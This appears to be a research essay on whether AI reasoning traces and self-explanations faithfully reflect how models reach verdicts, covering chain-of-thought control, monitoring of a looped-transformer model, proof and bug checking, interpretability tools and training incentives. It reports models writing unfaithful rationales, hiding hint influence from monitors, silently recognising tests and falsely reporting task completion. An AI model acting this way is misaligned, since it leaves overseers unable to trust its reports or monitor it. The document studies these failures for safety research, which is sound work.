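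Deciding what counts as interpretable is difficult. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose three conditions in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. The model must have learned to produce the tokens by imitating material that people can understand. Developers must not have added new kinds of output that were not learned this way, or changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data. By this standard, the opaque serial depth of open-weight models has grown slowly in recent years and mostly follows their number of layers. By design, the measure does not account for ordinary post-training, so a model can have a low depth and still write traces that are hard to read.

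### How well models control their traces

A trace is better evidence if the model cannot easily control what it says, because it is then more likely to be a by-product of the work than something composed to order. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported a test of this control in 13 reasoning models. Each of more than 13,000 tasks combined a standard problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lower case or to avoid certain words. The models complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of their traces. They often continued to break the instruction after noting in the trace that they were doing so.

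Control fell as models reasoned for longer. It also fell during reinforcement learning, by more than a factor of ten in one small open model. Larger models had somewhat more control. OpenAI concluded that control was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time, but added that nobody knew why it was so low or whether it would stay low. Following an instruction about lower-case letters is also only a rough proxy for disguising a reason.

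Six months later, OpenAI published different results for traces of similar length in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document on safety tests that accompanied the model's release in September. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra's control also increased during reinforcement learning, reversing the earlier effect of training. OpenAI was still looking for the cause. It was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the traces, and quite confident that changes to the architecture did not explain the difference.

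In one published example, Astra was asked a trivia question, which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse", and told to think about anything else. It filled its trace with descriptions of sunlight, a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and still answered correctly. The question needs only recall, so Astra didn't need the trace to answer it, and a reader can't learn from the trace how Astra found the answer.

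### GPT-6 Astra and recurrent depth

Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. In the tests, a second model tried to detect, for example, whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer or whether Astra had cheated on a coding task. When this monitor could see only the trace, it did worse with Astra than with Sol at most trace lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter traces, some of which were empty or nearly so, and the gap narrowed when Astra wrote more.

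Some of the gap remained even in long traces. In a set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in the trace looked independent of it. Researchers found the same pattern with planted cues in much weaker models. Although the trace had become less informative about the opinion's influence, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did.

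The necessity argument predicts that a model will need its trace less as it becomes able to do more silently, and Astra fits this prediction. With the trace switched off, it could do far more than earlier models, including tasks that demand an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as writing, "It looks like it can solve hard competition math problems entirely in its head." But the core of the argument held up, because OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning that a task required. A monitor that saw both its trace and its actions always detected when it was working on mathematics problems that needed a long trace.

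The network's design might be part of the explanation. Shortly before the release, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. As Kahn (2026) describes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*, the model passes each token through the same group of layers several times before it writes anything. This adds computation without adding weights, and none of the extra steps appears as text. A looped model can still write a reasoning trace between its answers, as Astra does, but more unwritten computation may go into each token of the trace.

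Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation in its current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means the number of operations that have to happen one after another. In the invented example, doubling the layers from 60 to 120 would cut the minimum number of intermediate tokens the model still has to write from 16 to 8. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an online analysis of the reports, argues similarly that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than an ordinary 64-layer model.

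A factor of two could still matter a great deal. The same analysis cites an estimate from open-weight models that each 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers doubles the length of task a model can do silently. At that rate, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The estimate is uncertain, and repeating old layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Geoffrey Irving of the AI Security Institute has objected more generally that a limit on depth is only useful if it is very low. Pachocki's comparison was also with GPT-4, from 2023, so it does not show how much deeper Astra is than Sol.

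Greenblatt worried mainly about what could come next. He pointed out that Pachocki's statement would be true even if Astra had a "dial" for the number of loops that OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could deploy the model at much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether the design made it natural to add many more loops in later models. Others told Kahn that they feared the precedent more than Astra itself, because competitors might take the technique further. Research on looped models gives mixed evidence. One small model ran with as many as 64 loops, but the largest looped model in the published literature used two, which suggests that adding loops may not always be worthwhile.

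Other designs would weaken the necessity argument much more. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of a full-bandwidth transformer, which passes its internal state from each token to the next along with the written word. The silent chain of steps could then grow with the length of the text, whereas a fixed number of loops only multiplies the depth by a constant. A full-bandwidth transformer would therefore no longer have to write its intermediate results in words.

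Pachocki thought that monitoring models through their traces was fragile and getting worse for reasons unrelated to architecture, and Astra's results are consistent with that. Depth limits how much reasoning a model can keep out of its trace, but training affects how much it actually writes down and how plainly. A weaker model's trace may therefore be better evidence about a given kind of verdict than that of a stronger model that could have reached the same verdict without writing out its reasoning. Engineers could test this for their own tasks by turning the trace off and seeing whether the agent's verdicts get worse. If they don't, the agent didn't need the trace to reach them. Outsiders cannot run this test on Astra, because OpenAI said when it released Astra that it had no plans to offer the model without reasoning.

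## The case for checking the work instead of the account

When an agent writes "I flagged this function because it puts user input straight into a database query", the word "because" may introduce the cause of the verdict or a justification for it. The sentence is true as a causal claim only if that feature of the code led the model to flag the function. As a justification, it offers a reason to believe that the function is vulnerable. Engineers have to experiment on the model to check the cause, but they only have to read the function to check the justification. Some people therefore treat a rationale as an argument about the code and leave open how the model reached its verdict.

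Herrewijnen and colleagues defended a version of this position in July 2026. They doubt that self-explanations are faithful, and they think the existing tests are unsuited to finding out. They propose also judging explanations by their actionability, meaning how far they help people make informed decisions and act on them. For example, a model could give a doctor the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor can weigh that evidence whether or not it describes the model's own reasoning. They suggest measuring actionability by comparing people who see the explanation with people who don't, using measures such as accuracy, time taken and harmful overrides. Because the goal is better decisions, Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that such decisions are weak evidence of fidelity doesn't count against the proposal.

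However, they call actionability a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute for it", and they ran no experiments. Faithfulness probably matters more when the reader can check less of the argument. For example, a doctor who has to trust the model's overall weighing of the evidence needs to know what went into that weighing.

### Discovery and justification

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave this distinction its usual names, the context of discovery and the context of justification. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) observed that real thinking is vague and may skip whole groups of steps that a complete argument needs. He wanted the theory of knowledge to study a "rational reconstruction" instead, an orderly version of the reasoning that is close to how people communicate it to others. One of his examples is a mathematician who finds a theorem one way and presents it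 in print another way. Nobody calls the published proof dishonest because it omits the false starts. A model's explanation of its own judgement can be acceptable for the same reason, provided that readers don't mistake it for a history of how the model reached that judgement.

Philosophers still argue about how to distinguish conceiving a theory from assessing the support for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, most of them make this distinction without assuming that one happens before the other. An agent that writes a test while hunting for a bug may be doing both at once.

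*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) applies the distinction to neural networks. In one of its cases, mathematicians suspected a link between the geometry of knots and an algebraic property called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This convinced them that a link existed, and they analysed the inputs and narrowed their search to three quantities. They made a conjecture, found counterexamples, refined it and proved the result. The proof does not depend on the rule the network had learned, which nobody knows.

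Duede's defence covers networks that suggest where to look. If people treat the output itself as the finding, or base a high-stakes decision on it, they need reasons to believe it, and a network's internal logic is too opaque to provide those reasons. The bare verdict "safe to release" lacks such reasons until someone produces separate evidence for it.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a particular function equals zero. These points help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that states mathematical arguments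 precisely enough for a computer to verify them. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic.

The next day, the communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

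1. The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported it the year before.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

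None of these grounds concerns how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. Alpöge published a rough timeline of the discovery, which Claude had compiled, and warned that some of its descriptions might make no sense. The proof would be just as good even if the whole timeline were wrong.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein used Claude to run an independent check. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He published the scripts and a log, so others can repeat the check without relying on the agent's account.

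Checkers can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's checkers in 2026, and a worry that an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had never seen an agent try this without being asked, but still built a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche was among the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

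A more common danger is that the computer checks the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles but is trivially false because it allows the numbers to be zero. The same post examines the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. The Riemann case is unusually strong because other people had settled the statement before the proof existed.

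Mathematicians accepted the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis well before they understood it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the version in ordinary mathematical language is 60,000 pages long. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

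### Tests, crashes and configuration faults

Engineers can often check an agent's finding in a similar way. Suppose the payments agent reports that the refund endpoint accepts negative amounts. An engineer writes a test that requests a refund of −50 and expects the service to reject it. The service accepts the request, so the test fails, which confirms the finding even if the agent only looked there because of an odd comment in the code. As with a Lean proof, someone still has to state the right requirement. If the company uses negative refunds to record corrections, the test fails even though the endpoint works as intended.

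Anthropic describes how Claude searched for bugs in GhostScript, a program that processes PostScript and PDF files. Claude first tried fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs) and then manual analysis, but found nothing significant. It then read the history of changes to the code, found one related to security, and looked for other places where the same function might still be unsafe. Finally, it built a file that made GhostScript crash. Anyone with the file can confirm the crash without knowing about the failed attempts.

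The security company Netskope has made this a rule for its bug hunting with Anthropic's Mythos model. In Netskope's *When Mythos Owns The Loop*, a claim becomes a finding only when an independent check can reproduce it from evidence such as a crashing input. That check is usually a second copy of Mythos, which works in its own sandbox and isn't shown how the first copy reached its claim, so a persuasive rationale can't influence it. Two copies of one model may share blind spots, but whether the program crashes doesn't depend on whether they agree.

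An engineer can confirm a configuration fault by changing the setting. If an agent blames an outage on a limit of 10 database connections, the engineer can raise the limit on a test copy under the same load, see the errors stop, then lower it again and see them return. Researchers run the same kind of experiment on models when they add or remove a cue in the prompt. Because the engineer changes the service instead of the prompt, the test identifies the cause of the outage but not why the agent made that diagnosis.

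### Judgements without a complete check

Reproducing a bug shows that it exists, but not how much it matters. Anthropic sends bugs found by its models to six outside security firms, which reproduce each one, decide whether it is real and then assess its severity. Severity depends on things a crash doesn't show, such as who can reach the faulty code and what an attacker would gain. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the record for each finding includes separate severity assessments from Claude and the security firm.

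A decision to release software is even harder to check because it combines many such assessments with a view of how much risk is acceptable. People can verify the facts in the rationale, but they still have to judge the argument as a whole. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found a model's explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong. An argument can also mislead when every statement in it is true. For example, it might list ten endpoints that validate their input and omit an eleventh that doesn't. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest having different models present arguments and counterarguments, but that would reveal the omission only if one of the models examined the eleventh endpoint.

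A finding that no defects exist is harder to check than a reported bug, because one crashing file proves that a bug exists, but no number of harmless files can rule bugs out. A formal proof sometimes can, as con-leche shows, but it needs an exact statement of what the software should do, and a payments service is unlikely to have one. Without such a proof, the main evidence is the search itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Bacon and Newton an older idea of scientific method, in which following the right procedure both produces a result and validates it. Negative findings still depend on procedure in this way. The agent's account of what it examined is therefore part of the evidence, and a false claim of complete review weakens the finding.

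A simple model shows by how much. Suppose the service has at most one defect, equally likely to be in any file. Let p be the probability of a defect before the review, c the share of files the agent opens, and d the probability that it notices a defect in a file it has opened. If the agent reports nothing, the remaining probability of a defect is:

P(defect | nothing found) = p(1 − cd) / (1 − pcd)

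In the payments example, let p be 20% and d be 80%. Reviewing all 40 files would leave a 4.8% chance of a defect, while reviewing 25 leaves an 11.1% chance. The false claim that all 40 were reviewed therefore makes the remaining risk look less than half its actual size.

A reader can learn c from the transcript but not d, which depends on how the agent judges what it reads. If the comment "approved by security" made the agent half as likely to notice a defect, the remaining risk would be 15.8%, and the report could look the same. So for negative findings, the process behind the judgement still matters to someone who only wants to know whether to accept the result.

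### Predicting, debugging and assigning responsibility

Where a good check exists, it is enough for people to accept or reject a result, but it is much less useful for predicting the next one. About 45% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code. The checked proofs couldn't show that the rest were correct, and OpenAI withdrew three papers without Lean code that turned out to contain a sign error.

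A record of many checks is more useful than a single check. Anthropic tracks a "true positive rate" for vulnerabilities reported by AI models, which is the share of manually reviewed findings that outside firms confirmed as real. A team could use such a rate to estimate how likely the next report is to be genuine, without reading any rationales. But the rate covers only bugs that the models reported, so it doesn't measure how many they missed. It may also change when the models review a different kind of code.

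Checks on output also tell engineers little about how to repair an agent. Suppose a test shows that the payments agent approved a service with a serious flaw. The agent may never have opened the relevant file, may have misread it, or may have trusted the comment. Each mistake needs a different fix, but the same test fails in all three cases. If the agent reaches a correct verdict for bad reasons, the check passes and engineers get no warning.

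The same gap makes it hard to assign responsibility. After a breach, investigators can reproduce the attack and establish that "safe to release" was wrong. They may then have to decide how much blame belongs to the programmer who typed the comment, the team that set up the agent, or the company that trained the model. The transcript can show that the agent read the comment before it approved the release, but not whether it would have approved the release without the comment.

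## The case for reading the model's internal states

Rerunning an agent without a suspicious comment can show whether the comment tends to change its verdict, but not what happened inside the network during the original run. Asking the agent to explain itself again only produces another explanation whose accuracy is in doubt. Some researchers therefore look for further evidence in the activations behind the verdict. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record these activations, but working out what they mean is hard.

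### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In a simple case, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, as taught in school. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how the model had actually reached 95.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a technique for tracing how a language model reaches an answer. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the output of Claude's neurons, using 30 million units called features. Only about 235 features are active at a typical token, and many of them respond to something a person can name. To label the features involved in addition, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature.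 They then calculated how strongly each feature active in "36+59=" influenced later features and the answer, and discarded the weakest links. The remaining features and links form a diagram called an attribution graph.

The graph for 36 + 59 contains two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feeding a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feeding an entry in a memorised addition table, which gives a sum ending in 5. The paths combine late in the network to give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

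The graph describes the imitation network, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppressed groups of features in Claude itself. Suppressing the rough-size features of the inputs weakened the rest of that path and left the last-digit path alone. Suppressing the table entry for 6 + 9 spread Claude's answers over a range of about five numbers, as expected if Claude still had the answer's rough size but had lost its last digit.

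The same features were active in the conversation where Claude explained itself. Its explanation therefore includes an invented cause, the carried 1, and omits a real one, the estimate of size. The part about adding 6 and 9 is closer to what happened. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

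Tracing can also distinguish a faithful reasoning trace from an unfaithful one. In the trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4", Haiku needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute. The graph showed it working backwards from the hint. The next step was to multiply by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to reach the new one. In a similar problem that needed only the square root of 0.64, the graph showed a real calculation, and changing the suggested answer did not change the result.

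Even these successful cases leave much of the computation unexplained. The imitation network for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the graphs represent the missing part as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. For a smaller test model, the imitation network matched the original's next token in only half of a set of less predictable cases. The method also copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them, so it could not show why Haiku attended to the suggested answer. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those prompts were mostly short, and each graph explains a single output token, whereas an agent's verdict on a payments service may depend on thousands of lines of code.

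### Turning activations into text

Tracing takes a lot of expert work for each prompt, so researchers have also trained language models to interpret activations. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model that answers questions about activations placed in its prompt. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) uses a prompt with a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, software adds a recorded activation at each placeholder, scaled to match the oracle's own. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers, including questions about the instructions a model had received, yes/no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the recorded passage.

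Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model gave hints about a word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On one of three kinds of secret, however, the oracle did worse than a method that ignored the activations and had the model finish a sentence beginning with words such as "The secret is".

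Oracles need training questions with known answers, and for most of what a network computes nobody knows the answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this problem by training two models together. A verbaliser V turns an activation h into a short text, and a reconstructor R turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

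L = average over h of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average over h of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing that average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

The reconstructor receives only the verbaliser's text. If the text omits something that the activation encodes, the reconstruction should be worse and the verbaliser should earn a lower reward. Good reconstruction is therefore a reason to expect the text to be faithful to the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a verbaliser might report honestly even on a model that would lie if asked directly, because the verbaliser's reward depends on capturing the whole activation.

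Both parts start as copies of the model under study. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first train it on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the input, which gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Training on reconstruction then raises the FVE to 0.6 to 0.8.

In one case, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and required it to use a tool they had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The verbaliser's text suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that result, and an attribution graph supported this account. The text also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

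### Objections to the verbaliser's text

The verbaliser makes many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked its claims about the input against the original text. For example, given a passage on Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though reconstruction improved. This weakens the idea that reconstruction enforces fidelity. It also casts doubt on the verbaliser's claims about the model's reasoning, which nobody can check against a text.

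Fraser-Taliente and colleagues respond that the errors follow a pattern. Claims about the general theme are right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurs at neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also damages the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true. They therefore look for repeated themes and confirm their conclusions with other methods.

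In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), Šekrst and Geld object to the training objective. They argue that good reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation. A text can do this without correctly describing what the activation does, just as a fingerprint can identify a person without describing them.

Denamganaï (2026) proves a related result in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. If a verbaliser wrote "safe" for activations representing "vulnerable", and vice versa, and the reconstructor had learned the same swap, the reconstruction score would not change, but the text would mislead every reader. Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which an autoencoder that started from implausible descriptions scored nearly as well as a standard one but made only about a tenth as many plausible claims.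 *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a baking recipe described as being about dogs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their objective does not require meaningful text. They rely on the early training with summaries, and on a penalty for drifting from that style, to keep the text readable. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the text, shuffled its points or translated it into French. Each change lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

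Even an accurate description may be of little use if it only repeats the prompt. Denamganaï tested how much readers could learn from the verbaliser's text, using about 95 conversations with each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and several false ones that differed in one or two claims. A judge model then ranked the accounts using either the verbaliser's text or the transcript. A score of 0% means the evidence was no more useful than evidence from the wrong conversation, and 100% means a perfect ranking. The judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma with the verbaliser's text, compared with 92% to 100% with the transcript. The text was much better at showing which conversation it came from, scoring 58% to 74% for Qwen, a result that fits Šekrst and Geld's argument.

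The transcript has an advantage in this test because the network computes its activations from the transcript. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the transcript doesn't settle. Running the model without the hint showed whether the hint had changed the answer. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, could detect the hint's influence. Both methods of turning activations into text did badly. The verbaliser's text never mentioned the hint, and judges who read it learned little about the hint's influence. They also learned little from an activation oracle, although the oracle received only a general question. Of all these experiments, this one is closest to the case of the "approved by security" comment in the payments example.

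Other experiments show that the text can contain information that is missing from the prompt. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned model on the same prompt and gave the difference to a verbaliser. The verbaliser named the secret word for most of the models, although none of the prompts contained it.

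Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised safety and capability tests as tests without saying so. On 10 of 16 tests, the verbaliser's text indicated this recognition in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those 10, Claude never mentioned it. The rate fell when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might encode only how artificial a prompt looks, which would produce the same results without any belief about being tested.

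Training can also make an oracle worse at reporting particular concepts. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game with a hidden word such as "leaf" or "moon". An oracle trained on the "leaf" model's activations became worse at finding "leaf", although they had expected it to become especially good at this. In the clearest condition, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different hidden word and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same word. The word was still detectable in the oracle's own activations, so the oracle was failing to report information it had. An auditor therefore can't treat an oracle's failure to mention a concept as evidence that the model isn't using it.

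### Detecting false completion reports

A probe avoids some of these problems because it produces a score instead of a written explanation. In *MCAIR* (October 2026), Xu, Song and colleagues used one to detect agents that falsely report completing a task. They ran three small open models on tasks with obstacles, such as a needed file that the agent couldn't open, and on similar tasks in which every tool worked. Some prompts pressed the agent not to give up, some were neutral and some asked for honesty about failures. Of the 3,210 usable runs, 940 ended in a report that wrongly claimed or implied success. An honest report of failure counted as faithful.

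At each step, the system records the activation at the last token of the input. The probe combines the activation from the first step, which reflects the original task, with the average over the last few steps and the activation from the current step. It uses these to estimate the risk of a false report, so it can raise an alarm before the agent has finished.

Xu and colleagues compared the probe with two judge models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, which received the final report with all, part or none of the transcript. The table gives the best score either judge achieved in any condition.

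| Agent's model | F1, best judge | F1, MCAIR | AUC, best judge | AUC, MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.766 | 0.791 | 0.844 | 0.923 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.734 | 0.801 | 0.825 | 0.909 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.702 | 0.786 | 0.838 | 0.934 |

F1 combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of false reports that the detector caught. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen false report gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen faithful one. The judges that read the full transcript could in principle have matched the probe, because the transcript shows whether the agent completed the task. Both judges are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a stronger judge might match it. All the false reports came from tasks designed to fail, so the probe may partly be detecting failure itself. The faithful runs include honest reports of failure, which limits this problem but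 may not remove it.

MCAIR also tries to correct the agent by interrupting it when the estimated risk passes 50% and telling it to check its progress, or its final report, against the evidence it has obtained. When the prompt told agents not to give up, MCAIR reduced false reports from 80.9% to 19.7% of runs for Qwen3-8B and from 57.9% to 18.4% for Gemma. Asking for honesty in the prompt lowered the rates to 33.1% and 37.7% without MCAIR, and to 9.8% and 14.0% with it. The main comparison did not include agents that received the same interruptions whatever their risk score, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the probe and how much from telling the agent to check its work.

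A probe takes much less compute to run than an autoencoder, which generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and a review of 40 files could easily exceed that. But a probe's risk score does not show which statement in a report is false, or what led the agent to its verdict.

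### Testing an explanation by changing the activations

A verbaliser is itself a language model that produces plausible text, so using one to check an agent's rationale leaves a second rationale to check. A third model could assess that second rationale, but its output would raise the same doubt. Experiments on the network can avoid this problem because their results don't depend on how convincing the explanation is.

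Šekrst and Geld take one of Lindsey and colleagues' experiments as the standard. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the attribution graph suggested that it first identified the state as Texas. Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the Texas features with features for California. The model answered "Sacramento", but a different answer could have shown that the explanation was wrong.

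Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran similar tests with their autoencoder. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, the verbaliser's text suggested that Claude planned to end the line on "rabbit". The researchers edited the text to describe a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activations. About half the time, Claude then ended the line on "mouse" or "house". In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text and adding the resulting difference to the activations made Claude choose odd numbers more often. The researchers took this as evidence that the text had captured a belief that influenced the choice.

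Šekrst and Geld draw a weaker conclusion. The added difference carries the meaning of the edit, so Claude may have responded as if the prompt had said that even numbers were penalised. They think the test shows that the activation affects the choice, but not that "belief" is the right name for what the activation represents.

Intervening on a model's internal states can also give a partial answer. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied how the small model GPT-2 chooses between two names to complete a sentence. Features that responded strongly to particular names did influence the choice, but the model still chose correctly in 98% of cases with fifteen of them switched off at once. In the payments example, an engineer could suppress the activations that seem to represent the comment "approved by security" and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, and suppressing other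 activations to the same degree does not change it, the comment probably mattered. If the verdict stays the same, the comment may still have influenced it by another route through the network.

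## Does training reward plausibility over fidelity?

Reading a model's activations may show that a rationale is false, but it doesn't explain why the model learned to write false ones. A common explanation is that training rewards rationales for looking convincing, because the people and models that grade them cannot see the process behind the judgement. This explanation fits some stages of training better than others.

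### Pre-training on other people's reasons

During pre-training, the model learns to predict each next token in existing text. Its loss for a token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave that token. Much of this text contains explanations, such as a code reviewer's comment that a change is unsafe because it puts user input into a query. The model lowers its loss by learning which reasons people tend to give for which code. The text doesn't record how the model itself would have judged the code, so the model gets no practice at describing its own process.

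Imitating human explanations can still produce faithful ones when the model relies on the same features of the code as a human reviewer, but not when it works differently from people, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59. The model may also learn to omit what people omit. Recruiters rarely write that they chose a candidate because of their sex, so a model that imitates them is already more likely to leave sex out of its explanation than to mention it, before anyone rewards it for doing so. Some of the gap would therefore probably exist without any later training.

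### What a preference grader can see

In preference training, people compare responses, and developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which responses people prefer. The developers then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the push for more plausible explanations, which they attribute mainly to demand for user-friendly products, may reduce fidelity.

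A simple formula shows how this could happen. Suppose the reward for a response is

R = A + P

where A is the quality of the answer and P is the plausibility of the rationale. Neither term depends on what caused the answer. Two responses with the same text get the same reward, even if one describes the model's process correctly and the other doesn't.

Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. If π₀ is the starting model's distribution over responses and π is the trained model's, training tries to maximise

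average R under π − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where y is a response and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This follows because the quantity to maximise equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*), and the KL term is zero only when π matches π\*.

Suppose the payments agent can write one of two rationales for the same verdict. It can honestly admit that it opened only 25 files and gave weight to a reassuring comment, or it can invent a full review. Each rationale starts with a probability of 50%, and the grader scores the honest one 0.4 and the invented one 0.8. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the invented rationale by exp(0.4/0.2), or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 88%.

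| Score of honest rationale | Score of invented rationale | β | Final share of invented rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 98% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 12% |

In the last row, the honest rationale is also the more convincing one, so the same kind of reward makes the model more honest. Rewarding plausibility therefore widens the gap only where honesty lowers the score. This can happen even if the model rarely invents rationales at first. If the invented rationale in the second row started at 5%, it would end at 28%.

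The formula leaves out a grader's ability to check claims against the transcript. A grader can see there that the agent opened 25 files and mark down the claim of a full review, but the transcript doesn't show how much weight the comment had in the verdict. Preference training should therefore be better at correcting false claims about actions than false claims about causes, provided the grader checks.

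### An experiment where honesty costs reward

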